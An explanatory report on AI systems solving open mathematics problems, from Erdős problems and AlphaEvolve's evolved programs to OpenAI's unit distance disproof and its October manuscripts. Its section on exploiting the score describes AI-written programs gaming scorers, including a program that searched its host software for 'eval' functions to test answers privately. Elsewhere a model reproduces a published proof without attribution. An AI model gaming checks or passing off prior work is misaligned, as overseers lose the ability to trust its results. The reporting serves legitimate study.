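To judge novelty, Feng and colleagues searched the literature, consulted outside experts and scanned the logs of Aletheia's reasoning. Checking whether a solution was already known, and whether it answered the intended question, took longer than any other part of the project. Their count of new solutions fell from nine to four because of earlier literature, not mathematical errors. They call their classification an upper bound on novelty, and think people may have found the remaining solutions too without considering them important enough to publish. None of the four would have made a research paper on its own. They conclude that the problems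 stayed open through "obscurity rather than difficulty".

Problem 397 was really a competition problem. It concerns the numbers $\binom{2m}{m}$, which count the ways to choose $m$ things from $2m$, and asks whether two products of different numbers of this kind can be equal in only finitely many cases. Aletheia found an infinite family of equal products, starting with

$$\binom{6}{3}\binom{8}{4}\binom{100}{50} = \binom{4}{2}\binom{12}{6}\binom{98}{49}.$$

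GPT-5.2 Pro later found the same family with the help of Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic that writes proofs in Lean. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) records that people noticed only then that the question was essentially Problem 3 on the first day of China's 2012 Olympiad selection test, which someone on a contest forum had complained was too easy.

### What the checks can exclude

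The consequentialism claim is about problems that are new to the solver, which are not always the ones that are new to mathematics. If Aletheia worked out its answer to problem 397, it had to search for it, even though contestants had already solved the problem in 2012. Its solution to problem 652 may be the first anywhere, but it follows immediately from published results. If a system remembers or retrieves a known answer and nobody notices, it looks more inventive than it is. Such a result would show neither that invention can do without planning nor that the system had searched for a proof.

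| Check | What it can exclude | What it cannot exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for earlier solutions | A claim of novelty, if the search finds one | An earlier solution in a side remark, in other terminology or never published |
| Reading the log of a run | That the system opened a particular page during the run | That it learned the result in training |
| Comparing dates | That a particular document was in the training data | That an older source contains the same idea |
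| Comparing the proofs | That the system copied a particular argument | That it adapted or combined others |
| Checking the proof in Lean | A logical gap in the proof of the formal statement | That the result is old, or that the statement is not what the author meant |

Problem 1089 shows that a system's log can't rule out that it drew on a published solution. The problem concerns how many points in a high-dimensional space are needed to guarantee a given number of different distances between them. Two mathematicians had answered it in a remark in a 1981 paper, apparently without knowing that Erdős had posed it. Aletheia never opened that paper, according to its log, but the paper's sequel appears there many times. Feng and colleagues think this is very likely "subconscious" plagiarism, in which a system reproduces something from its training without attribution.

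The evidence is better for problem 935. Aletheia's construction matched one that Wouter van Doorn, a regular contributor to the site, had posted on another problem's page. Aletheia could not have copied it from him, because according to the log it had not opened that page, and he had posted his comment too late for it to be in the training data. But experts already knew the argument well, so Aletheia could have learned it elsewhere.

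A system may also fail to name a source it can find. Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 a question about error-correcting codes that had interested them for years. After several false starts, it gave them an elegant proof of half the answer. They then learned that Noga Alon had posted the full answer nearly three years earlier, and that GPT-5's proof was identical to his. When they later asked GPT-5 Pro in a fresh conversation what it knew about the question, it cited Alon's paper. It therefore seems worth asking separately for a proof and for earlier work on the question.

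A failed literature search is some evidence that a result is new. After October 2025, Bloom and Tao began to record cases in which language models had searched for an earlier solution and found none. Bubeck and colleagues call such a failed search a "soft certificate" that no solution is in print. Its strength depends on how common already-published solutions are. Suppose that half of a system's correct answers are already in the literature, and that a search finds 80 percent of those. Out of 100 correct answers, the search identifies 40 as old, but 10 of the remaining 60 are also old. Searches probably do worst when a solution appears in a side remark or uses unfamiliar terminology, and the hidden solutions to problems on Bloom's list tend to be of this kind.

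*From Solvers to Research* sorts the entries in Tao's public record of AI work on Erdős problems by how much people contributed and when they found related literature. When people contributed little to a result and knew of no comparable work beforehand, they later found some about three times in ten. This suggests that such late discoveries are common, but the record covers only reported results, and comparable work is not always a complete solution.

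Other lists have the same weakness. *OpenFrontiers* dropped a problem about groups during a review of an earlier version because the answer was already in the literature. First Proof tried its questions on language models beforehand to check that no answers were available, but a partial proof of one question turned up in an archived copy of the question author's website.

A recent theorem makes a cleaner test than an old problem. In August 2025 Bubeck gave GPT-5 Pro the first version of a new paper on gradient descent, a standard method of minimizing a function in small steps, and asked it to improve a theorem. The paper proved that the function's successive values trace a convex curve (one whose drops never get bigger) if the step size is at most $1/L$, where $L$ measures how sharply the function can bend. In about 18 minutes the model proved the result for step sizes up to $1.5/L$. A revised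 version of the paper had already raised the limit to $1.75/L$, the best possible.

The paper was too recent for the training data, the model's reasoning showed no web search, and its proof was quite different from the one in the revised version. A model that had seen the revision would presumably have given the revision's better number. Bubeck thought some experts could have found the improvement within hours. He had also told the model which theorem to improve and to change only the condition on the step size.

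## Improving bounds by evolving programs

A result is easier to recognize as new when it beats a record. Mathematicians publish the best known examples of many kinds of object, and a system that finds a better one cannot have copied it from those publications. One such record concerns the *kissing number* of a space, which is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In the plane, where the spheres are circles, it is six. Nobody knows the kissing number in 11 dimensions, but any valid arrangement gives a lower bound, and from 2022 the best known arrangement had 592 spheres. In 2025 AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, found one with 593.

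AlphaEvolve uses evolutionary program search, which also produced the scoring programs for FERMAT. This kind of search has improved dozens of bounds without needing to store a plan from one step to the next. It is therefore a good place to look for capable mathematical work done without a planning agent.

### The loop

A person starts by writing a description of the problem, a simple first program and a program that scores attempts. Bäuerle, Connors and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, explain that AlphaEvolve cannot modify the scoring program. The rest is automatic:

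```
database = {first program, with its score}
repeat until the budget runs out or a person stops the run:
    parents = sample programs from the database, favoring high scores
    prompt  = problem description + parents + their scores
    child   = the language model's rewrite of a parent
    run child under a time limit and score what it produces
    if the result is valid, add child and its score to the database
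    discard some of the weaker programs
return the program with the highest score
```

*Google's AlphaEvolve uses LLMs and evolutionary code to solve complex math* notes that AlphaEvolve's developers did not explain how their loop ends. The mathematicians whom Bäuerle and colleagues observed watched a chart of the best score and decided whether to let a run continue.

Suppose we want a ruler with five marks, at whole-number positions starting from 0, on which no two pairs of marks are the same distance apart. We want the ruler to be as short as possible. If $L$ is the position of the last mark, the scoring program works out the ten distances between marks and returns

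$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} -L & \text{if the ten distances are all different,} \\ -\infty & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Two rounds of the loop, with two rewrites in each, might go like this:

| Round | What the program does | Marks | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Doubles the gap each time | 0, 1, 3, 7, 15 | −15 |
| 1 | Increases the gap by one each time | 0, 1, 3, 6, 10 | −∞ (the distance 3 occurs twice) |
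| 1 | Takes the next position whose distances are all new | 0, 1, 3, 7, 12 | −12 |
| 2 | Does the same, but starts from 0 and 2 | 0, 2, 3, 7, 13 | −13 |
| 2 | Tries every ruler shorter than 12 | 0, 1, 4, 9, 11 | −11 |

The program that scored −12 in the first round becomes the parent for the second. No ruler of this kind is shorter than 11, but nothing in the loop can prove that, so the model would keep rewriting the program until the run ended.

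The last program searches for a ruler instead of building one by a fixed rule. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, mostly used AlphaEvolve this way. They gave each program a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object so far, so one slow call to the language model could lead to millions of attempts that each took little compute.

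### From cap sets to 67 problems

Google DeepMind (2023) presented an earlier system, FunSearch, as the first to make discoveries on open mathematical problems with a language model. Its best-known result concerns *cap sets*, which are sets of points with no three on a line, in a grid that has three positions in every direction and lines that wrap around the edges. The four-dimensional grid corresponds to the 81 cards of the game Set, where at most 20 cards can be laid out without a winning triple. The eight-dimensional grid has 6,561 points, and the largest cap set known before FunSearch had 496.

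In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues used a fixed routine that adds points in order of priority and skips any point that would complete a line. The language model rewrote only the short function that assigns priorities, so every program that ran produced a valid cap set. One program produced a cap set of 512 points. FunSearch also raised the best known lower bound on how fast the largest cap sets grow with dimension $n$, from about $2.2180^n$ to $2.2202^n$. In dimensions one to seven it only equaled the records, according to slides by Romera-Paredes.

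FunSearch needed millions of samples from a language model to evolve 10 or 20 lines of code. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in the white paper *AlphaEvolve* (2025), needs only thousands and can evolve programs of several hundred lines. Besides the arrangement of 593 spheres, it found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method.

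Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner then tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, mostly in analysis, combinatorics and geometry. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), it improved the best known result on 23 and matched it on 36, so it fell short on the other eight. The improvements were small. Gómez-Serrano thought an expert could have obtained any one of them in a few months, whereas his team, who weren't experts in many of the fields, needed a day or two.

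AlphaEvolve's results could depend heavily on what the team told it. One problem concerns sets in a finite plane with $q^2$ points. For every point in the plane, the set has to contain all of some line through it, except perhaps the point itself. The aim is to leave out as many points as possible. Without a hint, AlphaEvolve found sets that left out on the order of $q \log q$ points. For the values of $q$ in the experiment, mathematicians already knew how to leave out about $q^{3/2}$, which is far more when $q$ is large. The scoring program could rank the sets it was given, but it couldn't show that this much improvement was possible. When the team told AlphaEvolve that it was, without explaining how, AlphaEvolve immediately found sets that left out a fixed fraction of $q^{3/2}$ points, and it eventually matched the known result.

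For a related problem, the team used AlphaEvolve to find a general construction, Google's Deep Think model to derive a proof and a formula for the construction's size, and AlphaProof to write the proof in Lean. This arrangement, in which people decided how to connect the systems, is close to Drexler's picture of bounded services.

### Records since AlphaEvolve

Many of AlphaEvolve's bounds have already fallen. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild*, describe EinsteinArena, a website where AI agents belonging to many different people work on the same problems. The agents can read the scoring programs, download one another's best solutions and post on a discussion board. The site opened in March 2026, and by May the agents had set 11 records, including these:

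| Quantity | AlphaEvolve | EinsteinArena |
|---|---|---|
| Spheres touching a central sphere in dimension 11 | 593 | 604 |
| How nearly flat the convolution of a non-negative function with itself can be (1 is perfectly flat) | 0.9610 | 0.9626 |
| Total radius of 21 circles in a rectangle | 2.365832133 | 2.365832255 |
| Smallest distance between 50 points on a sphere | 0.5134719 | 0.5134721 |

Most of these gains are tiny. The second came largely from describing the function with 400,000 steps instead of 50,000. *ImprovEvolve* (Kravatskiy, Khrulkov and Oseledets, 2026) had already reached 0.96258 by evolving separate routines for starting, improving and disturbing a solution, after which a person scaled the program up.

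The kissing number is the exception. EinsteinArena fixes the number of spheres and scores an arrangement by its total overlap,

$$\sum_{i<j} \max\big(0,\; 2 - \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert\big),$$

where the $x_i$ are the centers of spheres of radius 1, all at distance 2 from the origin. A valid arrangement scores zero. This is much easier to improve gradually than a count of spheres, which stays the same under most small changes.

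After several agents had reduced the overlap for 594 spheres, one of them replaced the overlap score with a simpler quantity that a standard numerical method could minimize. This reduced the remaining error from about $10^{-10}$ to about $10^{-50}$. The agent then found that most of the inner products between the vectors were close to simple whole numbers, and rounding them gave an exact arrangement. Bianchi and colleagues then had agents look for larger arrangements. The arrangements of 594 to 600 spheres shared 496 vectors, and a search of a larger algebraic family led to an arrangement of 604 spheres.

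These agents changed the quantity they were minimizing and looked for structure in their failures, which resembles planning much more than AlphaEvolve's loop does. They also improved the bound by 11 spheres, compared with AlphaEvolve's one. But they had AlphaEvolve's work to build on, and agents can join EinsteinArena without disclosing who runs them, so nobody knows how much people steered them. The result suggests that planning helps with such problems, but it is only weak evidence of how much.

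The record of 604 still stood in September 2026, according to *New lower bounds for kissing numbers in dimensions 25–31* (2026). In dimension 12, the record has risen from 840 to 841. *GigaEvo* (2025), which describes an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, had aimed to beat 840 and ended by recommending the kissing problem as a future benchmark. The improvement came instead from numerical optimization with carefully chosen starting points. *Structure of kissing arrangements in R^12* (2026) also reports an arrangement of 842 spheres that almost fits. The largest inner product between two of its directions is 0.5009, slightly above the limit of 0.5.

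Simple loops can set records too. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) reports ten records for 28 dollars. Its system was a single script that called the model once per iteration and kept no database of programs.

### Where the planning is

Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, examined 121 runs of four such systems on six mathematical tasks and ten programming contest problems. Each run had 100 iterations. On the mathematical tasks, the best program was typically only six rewrites away from the starting program, and most of the other rewrites produced nothing useful. The most common type of edit adjusted numerical settings. About 30 percent of the lines of code the models added were exact copies of lines that an earlier rewrite in the same lineage had deleted, and this share grew as the runs went on.

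An agent with a plan and a memory of its failures probably wouldn't work like this. Pelleriti and colleagues also reran the prompts behind 36 breakthroughs, ten times each. The models almost never wrote the same program again, but the new programs typically recovered about three quarters of the original score. Much of the progress therefore seems to depend on the parent programs that selection has kept and put in the prompt. The researchers also took programs from the middle of mathematical runs and tuned their numerical settings with an ordinary optimizer. In 13 of 15 cases, this matched or beat the best score of the whole run within 24 evaluations.

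A model may still plan within a single call. If it reasons about which change would raise the score and then makes that change, it is doing consequentialist planning on a small scale. But that planning ends with the call, and the scaffold has to state the goal again in the next prompt. Georgiev and colleagues found that running a cheap model many times was the least expensive way to beat the published bound on an easy problem. Runs that used only expensive models sometimes did worse than runs that mixed in cheaper ones, possibly because weaker models add variety. But on a harder problem, the cheap model could not find the most elaborate constructions.

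The longer chains of intermediate goals came from the users. Bäuerle and colleagues followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments in three months. The mathematicians usually began with short runs, looked at the results, rewrote the scoring program and started again. One of them was looking for a small number of hyperplanes (flat slices through a high-dimensional space) that together cut every edge of a shape. AlphaEvolve made little progress because the score went up only when a whole hyperplane became unnecessary. The mathematician and the developers saw that the search was stuck and discussed guiding it by giving partial credit for cutting most of the edges, with a high penalty for each edge missed.

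Other mathematicians use AlphaEvolve as a tool in their own projects. In *Large solution-free sets via combinatorial degenerations* (2026), AlphaEvolve ran the computational searches, and the mathematicians supplied the ideas, methods and proofs.

### Whether the loop is consequentialist

Selection does not predict anything. It runs each program and keeps those that scored well, much as natural selection keeps whatever survived. The loop as a whole does search toward a target, which is the weakest version of the consequentialism claim. It also passes Soares's behaviorist test to some extent, since it reaches high scores from different starting programs and carries on when a rewrite fails. (How to measure goal-directedness in a system with many parts is a harder question.)

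The loop would not necessarily seek power. It scores each program on its own run, so a program that gathered resources for later generations would gain no advantage unless those resources also raised its own score. This makes long-term power-seeking hard to evolve. Short-term power-seeking is easier to imagine. If programs had internet access, and extra computing power raised their scores, selection could favor a program that took some, even if no model had predicted the benefit. Keeping the loop to its task therefore depends on limiting what programs can do, as well as on what the score measures.

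AlphaEvolve has helped improve computing hardware. According to Google DeepMind (2026), it proposed an unusual circuit design that went into the company's next AI chips. It did this because people asked for better circuits and scored the candidates. So a system can help increase computing power without planning to get any for itself.

The record bounds count against the view that every advance in research mathematics requires an agent with a lasting plan. They count less against Yudkowsky, who had already allowed for a "shallow mind" directed by an outer search program. Georgiev and colleagues think AlphaEvolve is good at finding constructions that were within reach of existing mathematics but nobody had taken the time to find. They think it is probably the wrong tool where progress needs a deep new idea.

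### Exploiting the score

In the ruler example, if the scoring program does not check that the positions are whole numbers, a rewrite can improve the score by dividing every position by 1,000. The ruler's length falls from 12 to 0.012, and the ten distances are still all different. Dividing again improves the score again. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that one such program can dominate the choice of parents until its descendants fill the population and further search is pointless.

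Similar things happen in real runs. Georgiev and colleagues sometimes needed a function that was positive everywhere, but their scoring program could check only finitely many points, and AlphaEvolve exploited the gaps between them. A mathematician in the study by Bäuerle and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve had created a new kind of list and changed what "length" meant for it. AlphaEvolve could not change the scoring program, but it could still submit objects that the program scored incorrectly. Another participant said that when a run seemed to be going well, AlphaEvolve was often cheating.

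Some exploits are small enough to be mistaken for progress. *FrugalEvo* (2026) reports spending $1.68 to pack 26 circles into a square with radii totaling 2.635996, compared with AlphaEvolve's 2.635983. The newer program finished by enlarging the circles slightly, within the rounding error that the scoring program allows. Adding half a millionth to each radius would account for the whole difference, so the new total may not reflect a better packing. Bianchi and colleagues had to raise the precision of their kissing-number checker to 80 digits because standard computer arithmetic could not distinguish valid arrangements from invalid ones.

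*Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026) describes a task outside mathematics in which programs had to plan data transfers between cloud computing centers using only the information provided. Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote one program that searched the software running it for functions with names like "sim" and "eval", then tried to use them to test several answers privately and submit the best. Gillen expected research systems to look outside the task for whatever they are missing, and this program did so on a small scale.

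None of these systems needed a lasting aim of its own. Optimization alone can produce results that meet the stated request but aren't what people wanted. Older evolutionary programs found such loopholes even without a language model. One that was supposed to repair a faulty sorting routine produced a version that always returned an empty list, which is never out of order. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 cases of surprising behavior from across machine learning, including many of this kind.

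The newer exploits are less clear evidence that planning is unnecessary. Random changes to a program would almost never redefine the length of a list or search for a function called "eval". A language model can write such code because it has learned how scoring programs usually work, and it may have predicted that the trick would raise the score. Nobody has published the reasoning behind these edits, so the exploits could have come from planning within a single model call or from lucky guesses that were kept because they scored well.

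These cases are evidence that optimization does not reliably produce what its designers intended, which is part of the last premise in the argument for the consequentialism claim. They are not evidence for the part about resisting correction, since nothing in the loop resisted when the mathematicians fixed a loophole and restarted the run.

### Questions without a score

The method works only if a computer can quickly score thousands of attempts and distinguish near misses from hopeless failures. Even for bounds, it usually helps with only one side, either the upper or the lower bound. An arrangement of 604 spheres proves that the kissing number in dimension 11 is at least 604, but proving that 605 is impossible would require an argument about every possible arrangement.

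Even when a suitable score exists, the search can fail if the score used is poorly shaped. The mathematician with the hyperplanes worried that in such problems "the 99% case is very different from the 100% case", so partial credit might lead the search to arrangements that cut nearly every edge but could never be completed. *On the number of symmetric chain decompositions of the minuscule lattices* (2026) describes using AlphaEvolve to gather data for conjectures about ways of dividing up certain ordered sets. AlphaEvolve was sensitive to the choice of score and produced weaker bounds than earlier ones, though its runs lasted at most two minutes.

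Most research questions have no such score. A proof with one missing step may be nearly finished or may be beyond repair, and counting the completed steps won't show which. Scoring a new definition before anyone has used it is even harder.

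## Proving open problems that people had posed

Liam Price found that a language model can criticize a half-finished proof, though no program can score one reliably. Price, who studied some mathematics at college but left before finishing, asks a chatbot to solve an open problem, then pastes its answer into a new conversation and has the model look for mistakes. He repeats this until the solution seems to work. Quanta Magazine notes that companies automate much the same routine in their scaffolds. Price says he doesn't know enough mathematics to verify the results, so Barreto helps him find mathematicians who can.

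Each instance of the model receives only a proof and a request, with no memory of the project. Price decides what to pass on and when to stop, so any lasting aim in this arrangement is his.

He and Barreto also noticed that GPT-5.2 made little progress if they told it that nobody knew the answer. Barreto said they started "gaslighting it into thinking the problem is easier than it actually is". The model may have predicted that a serious attempt would fail, or it may have imitated the way people write about open problems. Wanting, in Soares's behaviorist sense, involves getting past obstacles, but here one discouraging sentence in the prompt kept the model from making much progress.

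### Problems 728 and 1196

On January 4, 2026, ten days after the mistaken claim about problem 333, Price and Barreto had a solution to problem 728 from GPT-5.2 Pro. The problem is about when one product of factorials divides another. The proof reduces it to finding numbers $m$ for which $\binom{m+k}{k}$ divides $\binom{2m}{m}$, where $k$ is roughly a chosen multiple of $\log m$. For example, with $m = 5$ and $k = 2$, 21 divides 252.

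We can check such a division one prime at a time. The number of times a prime $p$ divides $\binom{2m}{m}$ is the number of carries when we add $m$ to itself in base $p$. For example, 5 is written as 12 in base 3, and $12 + 12 = 101$ involves two carries, so $\binom{10}{5} = 252$ is divisible by $3^2$ but not by $3^3$. The proof uses a counting argument to show that every sufficiently high range contains some $m$ with enough carries for all the relevant primes. Aristotle produced a version of the proof in Lean, and Nat Sothanaphan, a software engineer active on Bloom's site, had ChatGPT turn that into a readable paper.

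Tao welcomed the result on the social network Mastodon in January, with several qualifications. He called the solution only more or less autonomous, because the system had received some feedback after a first attempt. People had also found similar results, with similar proofs, in the literature. Erdős had stated the problem incorrectly, and the site's users had worked out what he probably meant only a few months earlier. Mathematicians had therefore not spent decades trying to solve the corrected version, which helps explain why nobody had already published an answer.

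Problem 1196 had attracted more attention from specialists. It concerns primitive sets, in which no number divides another, such as {2, 5, 9, 21}. One way to measure the size of such a set is to add up $1/(a \log a)$ for each member $a$, which gives about 0.91 here. The question is whether the total can exceed 1 by more than a vanishing amount when every member of the set is very large. Price and Barreto published a solution in May 2026 with Tao, Jared Duker Lichtman and other mathematicians.

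Bloom was surprised that hobbyists and students with public chatbots had produced most of the new solutions, even though companies had more advanced models of their own. In May, however, a Google DeepMind team reported that its most capable agent had autonomously resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, for a few hundred dollars per problem. The team considered only problems already stated in formal logic. Two of the nine had been open for more than 50 years, according to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths*.

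When problems are stated formally, a computer can reject bad proofs, so the system can be useful even if it fails often. It failed on about 97 percent of the 353 problems. If each attempt cost 300 dollars, the run cost about 106,000 dollars, or nearly 12,000 for every problem solved. That is cheap for mathematics, but working through a list requires much less judgment than deciding which of the problems deserve a year's work.

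### The unit distance problem

Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can be exactly 1 apart. A square grid with spacing 1 gives about $2n$ pairs. Finer grids can do better because they also have diagonal pairs at distance 1. If the spacing is $1/5$, two points are 1 apart when they are five places apart along a row or column, or three places apart in one direction and four in the other, since $3^2 + 4^2 = 5^2$.

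| Grid spacing | Neighbors at distance 1 | Pairs in a 16 × 16 grid | Pairs in a 20 × 20 grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1$ | 4 | 480 | 760 |
| $1/5$ | 12 | 976 | 1,688 |
| $1/\sqrt{65}$ | 16 | 912 | 1,744 |

The finest of these grids has the most directions, but many steps from points near the edges lead outside it, so it gives the most pairs only when the grid is large enough. By choosing the spacing well, Erdős obtained about $n^{1 + C/\log\log n}$ pairs for some constant $C$. The extra term in the exponent shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. He conjectured that no arrangement could do substantially better, so that for any fixed $\varepsilon > 0$ the number of pairs would stay below $n^{1+\varepsilon}$ once $n$ is large enough. He later offered 500 dollars for a proof or disproof.

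On May 20, 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved the unit distance conjecture. OpenAI (2026) describes the model as a general-purpose reasoning model, with no special training for mathematics and no scaffold for searching through proof strategies. The company had been testing it on a collection of Erdős problems. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, confirmed the proof, simplified it and commented on it. They report that the model produced the mathematics "in one shot" and that people then improved the exposition with help from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

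### How the counterexample works

We can treat the points of Erdős's grid as complex numbers $a + bi$, where $a$ and $b$ are whole numbers. In this number system 5 is no longer prime, because $5 = (2+i)(2-i)$. Dividing one factor by the other gives

$$\frac{2+i}{2-i} = \frac{3 + 4i}{5},$$

which is the diagonal step in the grid with spacing $1/5$. A prime that splits into a pair of factors like this supplies new steps of length 1.

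The model turned to larger number systems, in which a single prime can split into many pairs of factors. If there are $f$ pairs, there are $2^f$ ways to take one factor from each pair. Some choices don't correspond to a number in the system, but enough do to give at least $2^f/h$ different steps of length 1, where $h$ measures how badly unique factorization fails.

These number systems have infinitely many members in every part of the plane, so the construction needs a way to select some. The numbers $a + b\sqrt{2}$ fill a line in the same way, but if we plot each one as the point $(a + b\sqrt{2},\; a - b\sqrt{2})$, they form a grid, and we can keep those whose coordinates are both small. The counterexample does this with $f$ complex coordinates. Its steps have length 1 in every coordinate, so they take many of the selected points to other selected points. Keeping only one coordinate then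 gives a set of points in the plane with all those unit distances intact.

Suppose that each extra coordinate multiplies the number of points by $A$ and the number of unit distances per point by $B$, with $B$ greater than 1. With $f$ coordinates there are $n = A^f$ points, and the number of pairs is about

$$B^f n = n^{1 + \log B/\log A}.$$

If $A$ were a million and $B$ were 2, the exponent would be about 1.05 however large $f$ became. Erdős's conjecture rules out any fixed exponent above 1.

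Keeping $B$ above 1 is difficult because larger number systems usually have sparser grids, which can cancel the benefit of the extra steps. In 1964 Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich showed how to build endless towers of number systems in which the grids do not become too sparse. Number theorists knew these towers well, but nobody had successfully applied them to this problem.

### Why people had missed it

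Gowers first heard about the result on a video call and thought the model had proved the conjecture. He spent the evening wondering whether mathematicians might soon be obsolete, and was relieved to learn the next morning that it was a disproof. He thought a proof would have needed a major new idea, whereas a computer might conceivably find a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky, though he didn't claim that this had happened. If a person had submitted the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the most selective journals, he would have recommended it without hesitation.

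Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample himself, using number systems of limited size. He had thought of letting the size grow, but he calls that "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out. One has to decide how large the primes should be, how many points to keep and how far the primes should split, and it is hard to keep any intuition about the effects. He suggests that AI systems may have an advantage because they can explore such territory for longer without getting overwhelmed. (In July Tsimerman announced that he was leaving academia for a job at OpenAI.)

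Will Sawin gives a more specific reason. The natural way to generalize Erdős's grid is to pick one larger number system and take more and more points from it. Sawin shows that every such system gives the same growth rate as the original grid, so there is no sign that a sequence of ever larger systems would help. As with Gowers's work on the cubes, scoring each step by visible progress would have ended the search. If the model was planning, it either had another way to judge that the idea was promising or continued without one.

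Gowers also proposes measuring a proof's difficulty by the hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. If the hints take $k$ bits and the expert then needs time $t$, the difficulty is roughly $2^k + t$, because someone without the hints could try every possible sequence. A machine could try all 1,024 sequences of ten bits, but there are about $10^{18}$ sequences of sixty bits, so a solver would need good judgment about where to look. For the unit distance problem, Gowers suggests that "look for a counterexample" might be the first hint, and he suspects that the whole list is fairly short. Xiao Ma, a mathematician at the University of Michigan, found that the publicly available GPT-5.5 could also disprove the conjecture with a small hint.

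If Gowers is right, the disproof is weak evidence about how AI systems handle problems that require long chains of surprising ideas. He thinks Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof of a related conjecture would need many more hints. But he expects AI systems to solve problems soon that will be hard to dismiss in this way.

Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the experts who wrote the companion paper could have found the counterexample with a similar amount of effort, but that nobody would have assembled them to look for it. She adds that one success does not show how often AI systems have claimed incorrect proofs. OpenAI did test its model repeatedly on this problem after checking the first proof. According to Understanding AI, the model succeeded about half the time when it was allowed the most tokens.

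### What people added

The model's proof established that the exponent could exceed 1 by a fixed amount but did not give a value. It used many primes and only two choices from each pair of factors, which required controlling how all those primes split. After reading the proof, Sawin saw that a single prime was enough if one also used powers of its factors. Alon and colleagues present the resulting argument in a few pages, though the explicit exponent they calculate from it is only about $1 + 6 \times 10^{-38}$.

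Sawin soon raised the exponent to 1.014114, as Senger (2026) reports in *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem*. The gain is slow, since $n^{0.014114}$ reaches 10 only when $n$ has about 71 digits. The best upper bound is still a constant times $n^{4/3}$, so the rate of growth remains unknown.

Four mathematicians, including Bloom and Sawin, then used related techniques to disprove the sum-product conjecture for real numbers. The conjecture is that if we add all pairs of numbers from a finite set and also multiply all pairs, at least one of the number of different sums and the number of different products must be nearly the square of the set's size. The four found sets of real numbers for which both counts are substantially smaller. The version for whole numbers remains open.

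*Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a 14,831-line Lean version of the unit distance disproof, which assumes two earlier theorems that the proof cites. People checked by hand that the Lean statements of those theorems matched the originals. Experts have confirmed the model's main result, and so has a computer, assuming those two theorems. But the people who simplified and extended the result also had to decide what was worth improving, and nothing in the announcement suggests that the model tried to do this.

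### The Jacobian conjecture and the August results

In July 2026 an AI system found a counterexample to Keller's Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture is about maps whose outputs are polynomials in their inputs, such as

$$(x, y) \mapsto (x + y^2,\; y).$$

The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches or shrinks small regions near each point. For the map $(x, y) \mapsto (x + y^2,\; y)$ it is 1 everywhere, and another polynomial map, $(u, v) \mapsto (u - v^2,\; v)$, undoes the first. Keller conjectured that a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse whenever its determinant is a nonzero constant. Any counterexample must send two different points to the same place, so one can easily check an explicit example by calculating the determinant and substituting the two points. But the example does not show whether the system planned its way to it or tried many candidates.

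On August 1, OpenAI published ten more results from an internal version of Astra, its next major model. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that the tokens needed to find the solutions would have cost roughly $2,000, but it does not report how many problems the model failed to solve. People prepared the manuscripts with the same model, which then wrote a Lean proof of each argument.

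One of the ten is in complexity theory, which studies how much computation a task requires. It concerns the permanent of an $n \times n$ grid of numbers, which for two rows $(a, b)$ and $(c, d)$ is $ad + bc$. The model proved that any arithmetic formula for the permanent needs at least on the order of $n^4/\log n$ operations. The main conjecture in this area is that the number grows faster than every fixed power of $n$, so the result advances a famous problem but is far from settling it. The Lean proof is good evidence for the result, if the formal statement expresses it correctly.

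### The October release

On October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. They belong to 372 families of results, and The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* explains that a family can include a main result, supporting arguments, consequences and alternative proofs. The number of manuscripts is therefore much larger than the number of problems that the model advanced. (Understanding AI gives yet another total, 706 results, without explaining how it counted them.)

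OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives 9 percent, but this isn't a success rate, because some families contain only partial progress and OpenAI published only what it considered significant. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants the company to also publish the problems the model failed to solve.

The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated a central argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, in some cases to repair proofs or correct claims. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts with finding the sign error, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*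 repeats OpenAI's statement that an internal audit discovered the problems.

By late November, about 42 percent of the main results had Lean proofs, according to the repository. Sutherland expected most of the rest to be correct or fixable but thought some would contain errors, possibly serious ones. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and thought seven were relevant. Only one of those seven had a Lean proof. *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026) reports that a mathematician told the writer, a colleague, that the paper on one of his favorite problems was unintelligible.

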